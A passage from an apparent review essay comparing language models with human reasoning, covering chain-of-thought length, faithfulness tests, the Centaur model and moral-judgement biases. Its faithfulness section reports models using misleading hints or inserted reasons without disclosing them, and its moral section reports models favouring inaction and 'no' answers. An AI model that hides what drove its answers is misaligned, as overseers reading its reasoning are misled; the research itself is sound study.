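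The arithmetic results are better evidence that the models are not just following a habit of writing. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder sums, such as sums of two numbers and sums of three, the models wrote more on the harder ones. People were significantly slower on sums that required a carry when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written as words. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern.

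Copying the appearance of reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to produce the match with human times. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment on models trained to imitate other reasoning models' chains of thought. The imitators still wrote extended reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

### Giving up and carrying on

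People and models can both spend longer on hard problems but differ in when they stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles, along with attempts by several reasoning models. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer chains of thought, but the correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.30).

Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer. Before Wang adjusted for differences between puzzles, the models' failed chains of thought were typically more than twice as long as their successful ones.

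Many people probably gave up early when they weren't making progress. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid. But the slowest quarter had a median of 79, so other people worked hard and still failed. Incentives may partly explain the difference between people and models. A participant who gives up saves time, while training that rewards only correct answers doesn't encourage a model to stop.

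The results for models are less certain than those for humans, because the data contained only one attempt by each model at each puzzle. Wang therefore compared different models on the same puzzle, rather than repeated attempts by one model. The pattern was similar for intuitive judgements but less clear for relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight mistakes and the direction of the models' result depended on the method of analysis.

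### Do models use the same kinds of steps?

Psychologists often study deliberation by asking people to think aloud as they solve a problem. To compare transcripts of this with models' chains of thought, researchers need to label the steps in both the same way. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) provides 28 labels drawn from theories of human reasoning. Four describe properties of sound reasoning, such as freedom from contradiction. Five describe ways of controlling it, such as setting goals, and seven describe ways of organising information, such as by cause and effect. The other 12 are operations, such as breaking a problem into parts or going back to correct a step.

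The study illustrates the labels with a child building a spaceship from LEGO bricks. Checking whether two bricks connect is verification, which tests a single step. Judging whether the spaceship is turning out as intended is evaluation, which may lead the child to change the plan. A record could contain plenty of verification and almost no evaluation.

The first version of the study applied these labels to more than 170,000 chains of thought from 17 models and to 54 records of people thinking aloud. It reported that models used a narrower range of elements than people on ill-structured problems, which lack a clear goal or a standard method. With only 54 human records, the comparison gives much better evidence about the variety among models than about the variety among people. People also leave out some of their thoughts when they speak, but this would make their reasoning look narrower than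 it is, so it can't easily explain the wider range they showed.

A label can also lead readers to credit a model with a step that contributes little to its answer. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) quotes researchers who warn that expressions such as "aha!" and "but wait" may not have the same purpose as in human notes. In Wang's results on the ARC puzzles, failed chains of thought contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of similar length. Those words may have appeared because the model was having trouble, without helping it recover.

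*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) tested whether conversational reasoning contributes to accuracy. The study found features inside a model that were associated with conversation, including one for surprise. Strengthening the surprise feature produced text with shifts of perspective and conflicting views, while suppressing it produced flat text without internal debate. Strengthening it also improved accuracy much more than strengthening randomly chosen features. Strengthening even a random conversational feature improved accuracy by about four percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind.

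This is good evidence that something connected with the conversational style helps the model. But the intervention changed the model's internal activity as well as its text, so the written debate may not have been what helped. The same features might also make the model more likely to check its work or try another approach, a possible explanation that the researchers examined.

Written reasoning can affect a model's decisions. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, gave people and models a task that separated gathering evidence from using it to reach a decision. Longer reasoning greatly improved the models' use of the evidence. The models' results resembled people's, but their reasoning steps may not have.

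### Does the text report what produced the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. One way to test this is to add a misleading hint to a question, such as a statement that a professor favours option B. If the model then chooses B, researchers check whether it mentions the hint. In experiments in 2025, reasoning models often used such hints without acknowledging them.

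Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran this test on 12 newer open models. In 11.8% of the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted option over the right one, neither its chain of thought nor its final answer to the user mentioned the hint. The final answer alone left out the hint in more than half of all cases.

The type of hint made a large difference to where it was acknowledged. When the hint was a professor's opinion, acknowledgments appeared in both the chain of thought and the final answer in 58.8% of cases. They appeared only in the chain of thought in 72.2% of cases when the hint relied on consistency, and in 62.7% when it involved unethical information. Someone who reads only the final answer could therefore miss an influence recorded in the chain of thought.

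These rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method classified 69.7% of the chains of thought as faithful, and another classified 82.6% as faithful. The methods differed most on hints based on someone's opinion or on consistency. A small difference between two models' published rates may therefore reflect the scoring method more than the models.

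In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model's explanation may be incomplete without being unfaithful when it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. Someone who takes the train because it is fast and because a friend recommended it, but mentions only the speed, has given a true but incomplete explanation. They also found that many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models.

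The distinction between an incomplete explanation and a false one matters for deciding whether the written steps contributed to the answer. It matters less to someone who reads the chain of thought to find out whether a model relied on something improper, because an explanation that omits the improper influence can mislead that reader as badly as a false one.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted into models' chains of thought a reason to avoid an expected answer. To keep Einstein out of a reply, for example, they inserted either a hateful remark about humans or the milder claim that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The inserted text affected the models' answers, but the models tended not to disclose its influence. So a chain of thought can help cause an answer even when the model's later explanation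 leaves it out.

### Can meaningless steps help?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argues that people should not read chains of thought as thinking. In the group's experiments, models still reached correct answers when the intermediate text was corrupted or irrelevant. The Decoder's *Researchers say AI's chains of thought are not signs of human-like reasoning* reports that the group thinks the text works like a prompt, which can improve the answer even if it makes no sense to a reader.

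Other evidence suggests that words can help a model without their usual meaning. Arthur cites research in which meaningless filler tokens worked in place of a chain of thought on some tasks. This can work because extra tokens give the network more room to calculate, regardless of their meaning. A researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) says that much of the text in chains of thought isn't useful and can be removed.

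These results show that a right answer doesn't prove that the preceding text makes sense, but the meaning of that text can still matter. The inserted remarks about Einstein affected answers because of their content, and Dalton found that better written steps helped several versions of Olmo with addition. A model may use the meaning of some steps while treating others as little more than extra space.

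De Varda acknowledged to MIT News that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real calculation probably isn't in language. His comparison of effort can still hold, because the number of tokens might track the amount of work even if the words describe it badly. People may not reason in language either. Arthur cites evidence from patients with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, which suggests that logical reasoning doesn't depend on language.

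### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know why they made a choice. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their choices by drawing on general ideas about which reasons are plausible.

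Later experiments found an effect called choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

Some people use such findings to defend the claim that models reason. Jessica (2026), in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, describes their argument that if people can't always report their own reasoning accurately, it is unfair to demand complete accuracy from a model before saying that it reasons. A post titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* similarly argues that the hint tests refute the idea that a model's written steps alone determine its answer, but that this idea doesn't describe how people explain themselves either.

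The shoppers reached a decision somehow, even though their explanations missed one of its causes. This is a good reason to doubt that an unfaithful chain of thought proves a model isn't reasoning. But the fact that people's explanations can also be unreliable gives us no reason to trust what a model writes.

An explanation that a model gives after answering is the closest parallel to the human experiments. Claude claimed to have carried the 1 when it had added in another way, much as a shopper gave a plausible but mistaken reason for choosing a pair of stockings. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the text from which the model produces it, whereas the shoppers' explanations came too late to affect their choices. It is better compared to a record of someone thinking aloud while still working on a problem.

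The shoppers gave no sign of knowing that position had affected them. In many of Young's cases, however, the hint appeared in the chain of thought and was missing only from the final answer. Because the text that influenced the answer contained the hint, ignorance of the cause is a poor explanation for the omission.

We also have long experience of judging when to believe people's explanations of what they do. Someone who says she took an umbrella because it was raining is probably right. That experience is a poor guide to models, and findings about one model may not apply to another. In Young's study, the chain of thought and the final answer diverged in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Researchers can measure this directly by giving a model the same question with and without a hint, or by editing its chain of thought, and seeing whether the answer changes. They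 can't rerun a person's decision in this way, because they can't erase her memory of the first attempt.

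## Does predicting human behaviour or brain activity show a shared process?

People and models can both give mistaken accounts of their own reasoning, so some researchers test predictions instead. A network that can predict people's choices or brain responses may work as people do. The best-known example of this approach is Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

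### Ten million choices

The researchers gathered data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Most of the experiments were about learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, with the instructions first and then every trial and response. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the responses.

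To score a model, they looked at the probability it had given to the option each person actually chose:

Score = average of −ln(probability of the person's choice)

Lower scores are better. A person's choice scores 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50%, and 2.30 at 10%. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which are small mathematical theories that psychologists wrote for particular kinds of task.

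| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

On new participants, Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. This is a real improvement, but the comparison may have favoured Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameter values for all participants, so it couldn't adjust to an individual's habits, whereas Centaur could pick them up from the person's earlier choices in its prompt.

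Centaur's results on new tasks are uneven. It predicted people's choices well when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a familiar story. Its large lead over the cognitive model on the three-option task means less, because that model did little better than guessing evenly, which would score 1.10. The logic problems were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If these problems did too, giving each answer a 20% probability would score 1.61 and beat Centaur. Training on human choices clearly improved on Llama, but it may not have produced useful predictions of people's answers to logic problems.

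Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate choices itself. In one task it earned about as much as people did, and in another it reproduced the range of strategies found among them. It predicted human moves in simple games 64% of the time, but artificial players' moves only 35% of the time. People, too, predict human moves better than those of artificial players. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition. That may be true, but a network trained on human writing and choices could also show this difference just by learning which moves people usually make.

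### Centaur without the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur has to understand a task to predict people's choices in it. They altered the text Centaur received for the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. In one of these tasks, people saw trees with different amounts of leaves and branches and learned which kind grew best in each of two gardens.

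| Text given to Centaur | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| Trials and responses, no instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Trials and responses, with a false instruction always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Responses alone | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The first two results are weak evidence for this. The trials still mentioned trees and points, so a careful reader could have worked out the task. Also, Centaur is meant to predict what a person did. If the instructions say to press J every time but the person keeps pressing I, a good predictor should ignore the instructions.

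The third result is harder to explain away. Suppose someone presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A program that knew only this habit would score

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

This is better than the cognitive models' average of 0.56, though the program has no information about trees, gardens or points. Many people have such habits, so they could also help Centaur predict the behaviour of new participants. On at least two tasks, outperforming the cognitive models is therefore not evidence that Centaur makes decisions as people do. However, Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text than with any altered version, so it doesn't rely on habits alone.

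Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur team did not respond to the magazine's questions about the critique. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the magazine that a test of four tasks doesn't refute the whole programme but does shift the burden of proof, which seems fair. Binz's own institute, Helmholtz Munich, treats the matter as open. Its *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* says one of the team's next aims is to find out which of Centaur's computations correspond to decision-making processes.

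Other critics looked for things that Centaur can do and people can't. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics objected that it recalled too many digits and responded with superhuman speed.

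### The same score by different routes

Very different processes can produce the same choices, so a correct prediction doesn't tell us which process produced them. How much it should change our minds depends on how likely it was under each explanation:

New odds = old odds × P(success if the process is shared) / P(success if it isn't)

A match with human data that training aimed to produce is weaker evidence of a shared process than one that other kinds of network would probably fail to achieve. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the odds that a network shares our process start out even. After training on ten million human choices, it might have a 95% chance of predicting well if it shares our process and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Predicting well would then raise the probability of a shared process from 50% to only 54%. If the chances were 80% and 20% on another test, passing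 it would raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found a real case of similar scores with different causes. Players had to find the one button out of four that showed red 90% of the time. The other three showed red half the time. In each game, the player tried buttons for between two and 15 rounds, with some of the buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then named the special one. One red result from button A raises the probability that A is special from 25% to

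0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%

and one green result lowers it to about 6%.

A perfect player would win 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished the experiment won about 61%, about as good as the best models and much better than many others. The researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have won with the evidence each player had collected. This separates losses caused by trying the wrong buttons from losses caused by misjudging the results.

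| | Lost by trying the wrong buttons | Lost in the final decision | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | 60.5% |
| Reasoning models at high effort, on average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | 59.8% |

The last column subtracts both losses from 67.8%. People and models have similar scores there, but people were better at collecting evidence and the models were better at using it. Part of the gap in collecting evidence may come from the set-up, since models sometimes wasted a round by choosing an unavailable button, which the human version of the game prevented. Models based on Centaur's training did no better than comparable Llama models and won about as often as they would have by guessing. Learning to predict people's behaviour in 160 experiments evidently didn't teach them to play this game as people do.

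### Removing the most brain-like parts

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with brain scans of 94 people doing one of the tasks. They used a linear formula to predict brain activity from the model's internal vectors, and Centaur's vectors gave better predictions than Llama's or those of a cognitive model. But the formula can weight the many numbers in these vectors in whatever way best fits the scans, so it might succeed by using information that the network contains but doesn't use to make its choices.

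Removing the brain-like parts of a network is a more direct test. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did this with 17 language models. The models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. People had done a version with pictures while researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

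For each pair of the eight patterns, the researchers measured how much the brain signals from the front of the head differed and how much each attention head's outputs differed. An attention head got a high brain score if it separated the same patterns as the brain signals did. The researchers also ranked the attention heads in two other ways. One ranking identified function-vector heads, whose output, when copied into a scrambled problem, does most to restore the right answer. The other identified concept heads, which respond similarly to the same pattern in English words, German words or symbols.

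The researchers then removed heads in the order of each ranking and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of heads at random.

| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most brain-like heads | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

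The first row partly reflects the selection method, because the researchers chose function-vector heads for their effect on the right answer. The correlation between a head's brain score and that effect is more informative, and it averaged only about 0.02. Still, removing the brain-like heads did more harm than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so they contributed something.

One group of heads, called "novelty" heads, attended to the symbol that appeared only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, their attention tended to match where people looked. However, these heads contributed very little to accuracy. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 of them lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads usually lowered it below 50%. The match with where people looked came mostly from five patterns in which the symbol that appeared once was also the answer,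 so people may have looked at it because it was unusual or because they had found the answer.

These results apply to one measure of brain activity, averaged over a group of people, and this measure may reflect looking as well as reasoning. The remaining heads may also have compensated for some of those removed. Pinier and colleagues note that AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a different method and found units in language models that both affected performance and resembled the brain more than random units did. Brain-like parts can therefore affect a network's answers, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they do.

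### Shared mistakes about soup and stoves

The best case for a shared process comes from everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, since the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often got this wrong.

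People averaged 71%. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers fitted theirs best, got 61%. It had trouble with the same kinds of scenario as people did, with a correlation of 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format. When a second group saw some questions twice, people who had made a mistake the first time often repeated it, so carelessness can't explain all the errors.

The next test changed only an object that shouldn't matter. With coffee on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but with stew, fewer than 1% did. Gemma's accuracy also varied with the object and correlated with people's at 0.40. This is much better evidence than a match on familiar problems, because few theories would predict a difference between coffee and stew.

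But it may not be evidence of shared mistakes, because when nearly everyone gives the "wrong" answer, they may have understood the question differently. A reader might assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. People and models would then still resemble each other, but in how they fill in unstated details rather than in a failure to reason about heat.

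Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models for the cause of their match with people. Some attention heads affected the answer mainly when an irrelevant object changed, such as a painting becoming a mountain. Others affected it mainly when an important relation changed, such as north becoming south. Removing heads of the first kind reduced the match with people much more than removing heads of the second kind or random heads. The researchers conclude that models resemble people because both match patterns instead of applying abstract rules.

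The evidence for this is fairly good in the models. However, removing the object-sensitive heads also hurt accuracy more, and a damaged model may match people less for that reason alone. The evidence is weaker in people, because the researchers could intervene only on models. The most accurate models also resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, partly by avoiding mistakes that people made.

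### Interference and damage

If people and a network share a process, the same kinds of interference should affect both. In the button game, longer reasoning reduced the models' losses in the final decision by 10.9 points, but their losses from trying the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points. Cutting a model's reasoning short therefore mainly harms its use of evidence. Researchers could test whether the same is true of people by rushing them or making them remember a list of digits while they play. If people weigh evidence as the models do, this interference should harm their final decisions more than their choice of buttons. If it harms their choice of buttons more, the models are probably using a different process.

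A test like this is useful because it can provide evidence against a shared process even when the overall scores match. It needs new problems so that a model can't succeed just by having learned how people respond to time pressure in that particular game.

The effects of damage are harder to compare, because researchers can remove any attention head from a network but in people must rely on brain injuries, drugs or brief magnetic stimulation, which are far less precise. Pinier and colleagues damaged only the models, so their recordings can't show whether people need the activity at the front of the head to complete the patterns. Similarly, an attention head's resemblance to that activity didn't show that the model needed that attention head.

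A fuller experiment would disrupt a brain region in people, remove the attention heads that seem to correspond to it in a model, and compare the resulting mistakes. After seeing AAABAAA, for example, both the people and the model might start choosing A because it is the most common symbol, while still recognising which symbol appeared only once. A matching change in the kind of mistake would be much better evidence of a shared process than a matching fall in accuracy, because almost any serious damage makes performance worse.

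## Do language models reach the moral verdicts that people reach?

Researchers can test moral verdicts as they tested the scenarios about soup and stoves, by changing one detail and checking whether the answer changes. Breaking a neighbour's window is wrong, but breaking it to save a child from a fire is right. Breaking it to find out what noise it makes is still wrong. Anyone who judges these cases properly has to consider the act together with the reason for it, even in combinations they have never met.

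The moral weight of a phrase can depend on the act it goes with, so a model can't match people's moral verdicts by giving each phrase a fixed value and adding up the values. "If it amuses everyone" counts in favour of telling a silly joke at dinner, but it doesn't excuse mocking a classmate's stammer and probably makes the mockery crueller.

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, an early attempt to train a language model to make moral judgements. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *INCOHERENT BY DESIGN?*, report that its training data contained 1.7 million crowdsourced ethical judgements, and take Delphi as a sign that models can imitate people's ethical patterns if developers train them to. But imitation after training on so many judgements is weak evidence that a model combines acts and reasons correctly, because a new question may closely resemble a training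 example, as randomly chosen SCAN commands resembled theirs.

Language models have more difficulty imitating people's judgements about exceptions to rules. Most people object to queue-jumping, but they would let someone walk to the front to return a dropped wallet. Nobody can list every such exception in advance, so people have to think about what the rule is for. Jin and colleagues tested language models on such exceptions in 2022, and Nokhiz and colleagues describe the result as a failure to capture the flexibility of human moral judgement. The models tested are too old for this result to be strong evidence about current ones.

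### Broad agreement, fragile answers

Even older models agreed with people on the main points of well-known dilemmas. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 to choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The models broadly shared people's preferences to save humans over pets and to save more lives, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in other ways. The models' preferences also tended to be more extreme than people's.

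In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, stopping the trolley requires pushing a man in front of it. People are less willing to push the man than to divert the trolley. *A moral Turing test* reports that two models from the GPT-3.5 series showed a similar difference.

An average preference can hide the fact that a model has no settled answer. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley question to GPT-4o 1,000 times. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer otherwise. So a person who asked twice would get one yes and one no about a quarter of the time:

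2 × 0.415 × 0.307 ≈ 25%

The early reasoning model o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time. Its responses to the footbridge case were much less consistent. It answered yes 40.1% of the time and no 19.4% of the time, and refused to answer in a third of cases.

Models' verdicts can also depend on how a question is laid out. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as minor as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements can't be upheld. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures for how closely models match people. It doesn't show that models disagree with people about pets or numbers of lives, since some of the agreement might remain in a test that balanced the labels and order of the options.

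The order of the options also affects models' answers to questions outside morality. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice opinion questions, and the models picked the first option 77–79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave people and models exactly the same questions to make the comparison direct. Because this doesn't stop a model from favouring the first option, the researchers ran extra tests for such biases.

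### Doing nothing and answering no

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether people are just as inconsistent by giving the same problems to people and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first of its four studies had 285 participants from a representative US sample. It used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

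Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that, in moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

In conflicts over the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. The models may have had separate tendencies towards altruism and inaction, which would work against each other when helping required action and reinforce each other when it didn't.

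The models also had a bias towards answering "no". Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The models often answered no both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it, although you have to do one or the other. The researchers measured this bias in everyday situations based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models. In another study, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic. Both biases appeared again in the models, while people's answers stayed relatively stable.

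Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had further training as a chatbot, and the third was Centaur, trained on human choices. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model to behave as the company and its users wanted.

This is fairly good evidence, because all three versions began as the same model. The comparison with the original Llama is weaker, because a model that answered almost at random would also show no bias on average. Llama's lack of bias is informative only if its answers otherwise made sense. Centaur is a better comparison because it predicts many human choices well.

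### Two questions about a deer

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested omission bias on a larger set of 218 scenarios. Each has two versions that differ in what will happen if you do nothing. In one scenario, you have badly injured a deer with your car, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, he is waiting for your decision, and you decide whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and you decide whether to stop him.

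| Have him do it? | Stop him? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Wants the deer put down both times |
| No | Yes | Wants the deer left alive both times |
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |

The researchers tested eight models and later added five more. The table gives the results for six of the 13.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
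| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family. The rate of omission bias was 49.1% in the Llama model with 8 billion weights and 11% in the one with 70 billion. But a model can have a low rate of omission bias and still be inconsistent, as Gemini 2.0 Flash was. GPT-4o's result is surprising because it was one of the four models that, as a group, strongly preferred inaction in the earlier experiments. The size of the bias evidently depends a lot on the dilemmas and on how researchers ask about them.

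These rates are also higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. To select the scenarios, Lee and colleagues had a model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the cases where at least two consistently favored opposite outcomes. The first eight models averaged 30% omission bias on these scenarios, but 17% on a random sample from the full pool of 657.

A more serious problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions of every scenario. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100% for omission bias, even if it had no preference for inaction. So the test separates a preference for inaction from a preference about the deer, but it doesn't separate either from a tendency to answer "no". Researchers could fix this by adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where inaction would require a "yes".

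When the models reasoned step by step before they answered, their average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%. Part of that drop came from models answering "yes" to both questions more often, which is also inconsistent, but consistent answers rose from 63.7% to 71.7%. In one scenario, a doctor's colleague illegally gives vital medicine to poor patients. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B would neither report the colleague nor withdraw a report that was about to be submitted. With it, the model still declined to report him but chose to withdraw the report, treating the case as an exception to the rule in both versions.

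Other kinds of reflection increased omission bias. The average rose to 40.4% when the researchers asked the models for a tentative answer and then the best argument against it, and to 56.7% when they asked the models to imagine the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with a hasty preference for inaction may use the rest of its reasoning to justify it. Asking for a moral principle first lowered the average, although it raised the rate in the smaller Llama model from 49.1% to 89.6%.

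### Separating the word from the verdict

Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that someone who answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" affirms what the question proposes, uses the word "yes", and may also be choosing the option printed first. If a model changes its verdict when the question becomes "Do you oppose?", any of these three might be the reason.

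Huang tested whether the words "yes" and "no" affected models' verdicts by giving ten models 20 dilemmas in many forms. He also varied how much the models reasoned, for a total of 23 configurations, and ran about 1.35 million trials. For each dilemma, he compared how often a model supported a course of action when "yes" meant support and when "no" did. A difference of 0 means the word had no effect, and −1 means the model always answered "no".

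Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first and −0.49 when "no" came first. Half the sum of these scores gives the effect of the word, because the effects of position cancel out. Half the difference gives the effect of position:

Effect of the word = ½ × (−0.91 − 0.49) = −0.70

Effect of position = ½ × (−0.91 + 0.49) = −0.21

So Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias toward the word "no" and a weaker one toward whichever option came last. The exact figures are uncertain because this configuration gave fewer usable answers than planned, but they make it more likely that some of the model's apparent omission bias in the deer test was a preference for "no".

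GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, seemed to have almost no bias on the standard yes-no test, which would have placed it among the best models without revealing its main problem. When it answered with neutral labels such as A and B, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. This effect was +0.42 on the same scale, the largest of any configuration, and it also appeared with other sets of labels.

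These biases mattered most when a model was close to undecided. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that a model supports a course of action:

P(support) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's own view, from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favour), which Huang estimated from ratings on numerical scales. The strength of the bias is m, which is added when the wording favours support and subtracted when it doesn't, and s sets how gradually the answers change as the view changes. If m is 0.3 and s is 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) would support the action 82% of the time with one wording and 18% with the other. A model with a firm view (θ = 0.8) would support it over 99% of the time with one wording and 92% with the other.

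A model can look unbiased just because the test contains few dilemmas on which it is close to undecided. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas, which hid two large biases that worked in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17, yet the word had almost no effect on its answers when it didn't reason. It did have some tendency to affirm what the question proposed.

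Some of the "no" answers may not reflect bias, because a person with no opinion about an action can honestly say that she neither approves of it nor opposes it. Huang treats the two questions as opposites, so he would count these answers as biased, and they should be most common where he found the largest effects. Having no opinion can't explain why changing the order of the options changed the answers, or why Luna tended to answer "yes" to both questions.

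Reasoning reduced some of the biases. Sonnet 4.5's overall score moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum setting. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word in place.

The models were much more consistent when they didn't have to choose between printed answers. Huang had them state a decision in their own words, and two other models classified each decision. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. These decisions also correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings (typically 0.87). So the models had steadier views on these dilemmas than their yes-or-no answers suggested. However, the dilemmas were familiar and their stories never changed,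 so a model with a steady view on all of them could still misjudge a new exception.

### Applying one principle consistently

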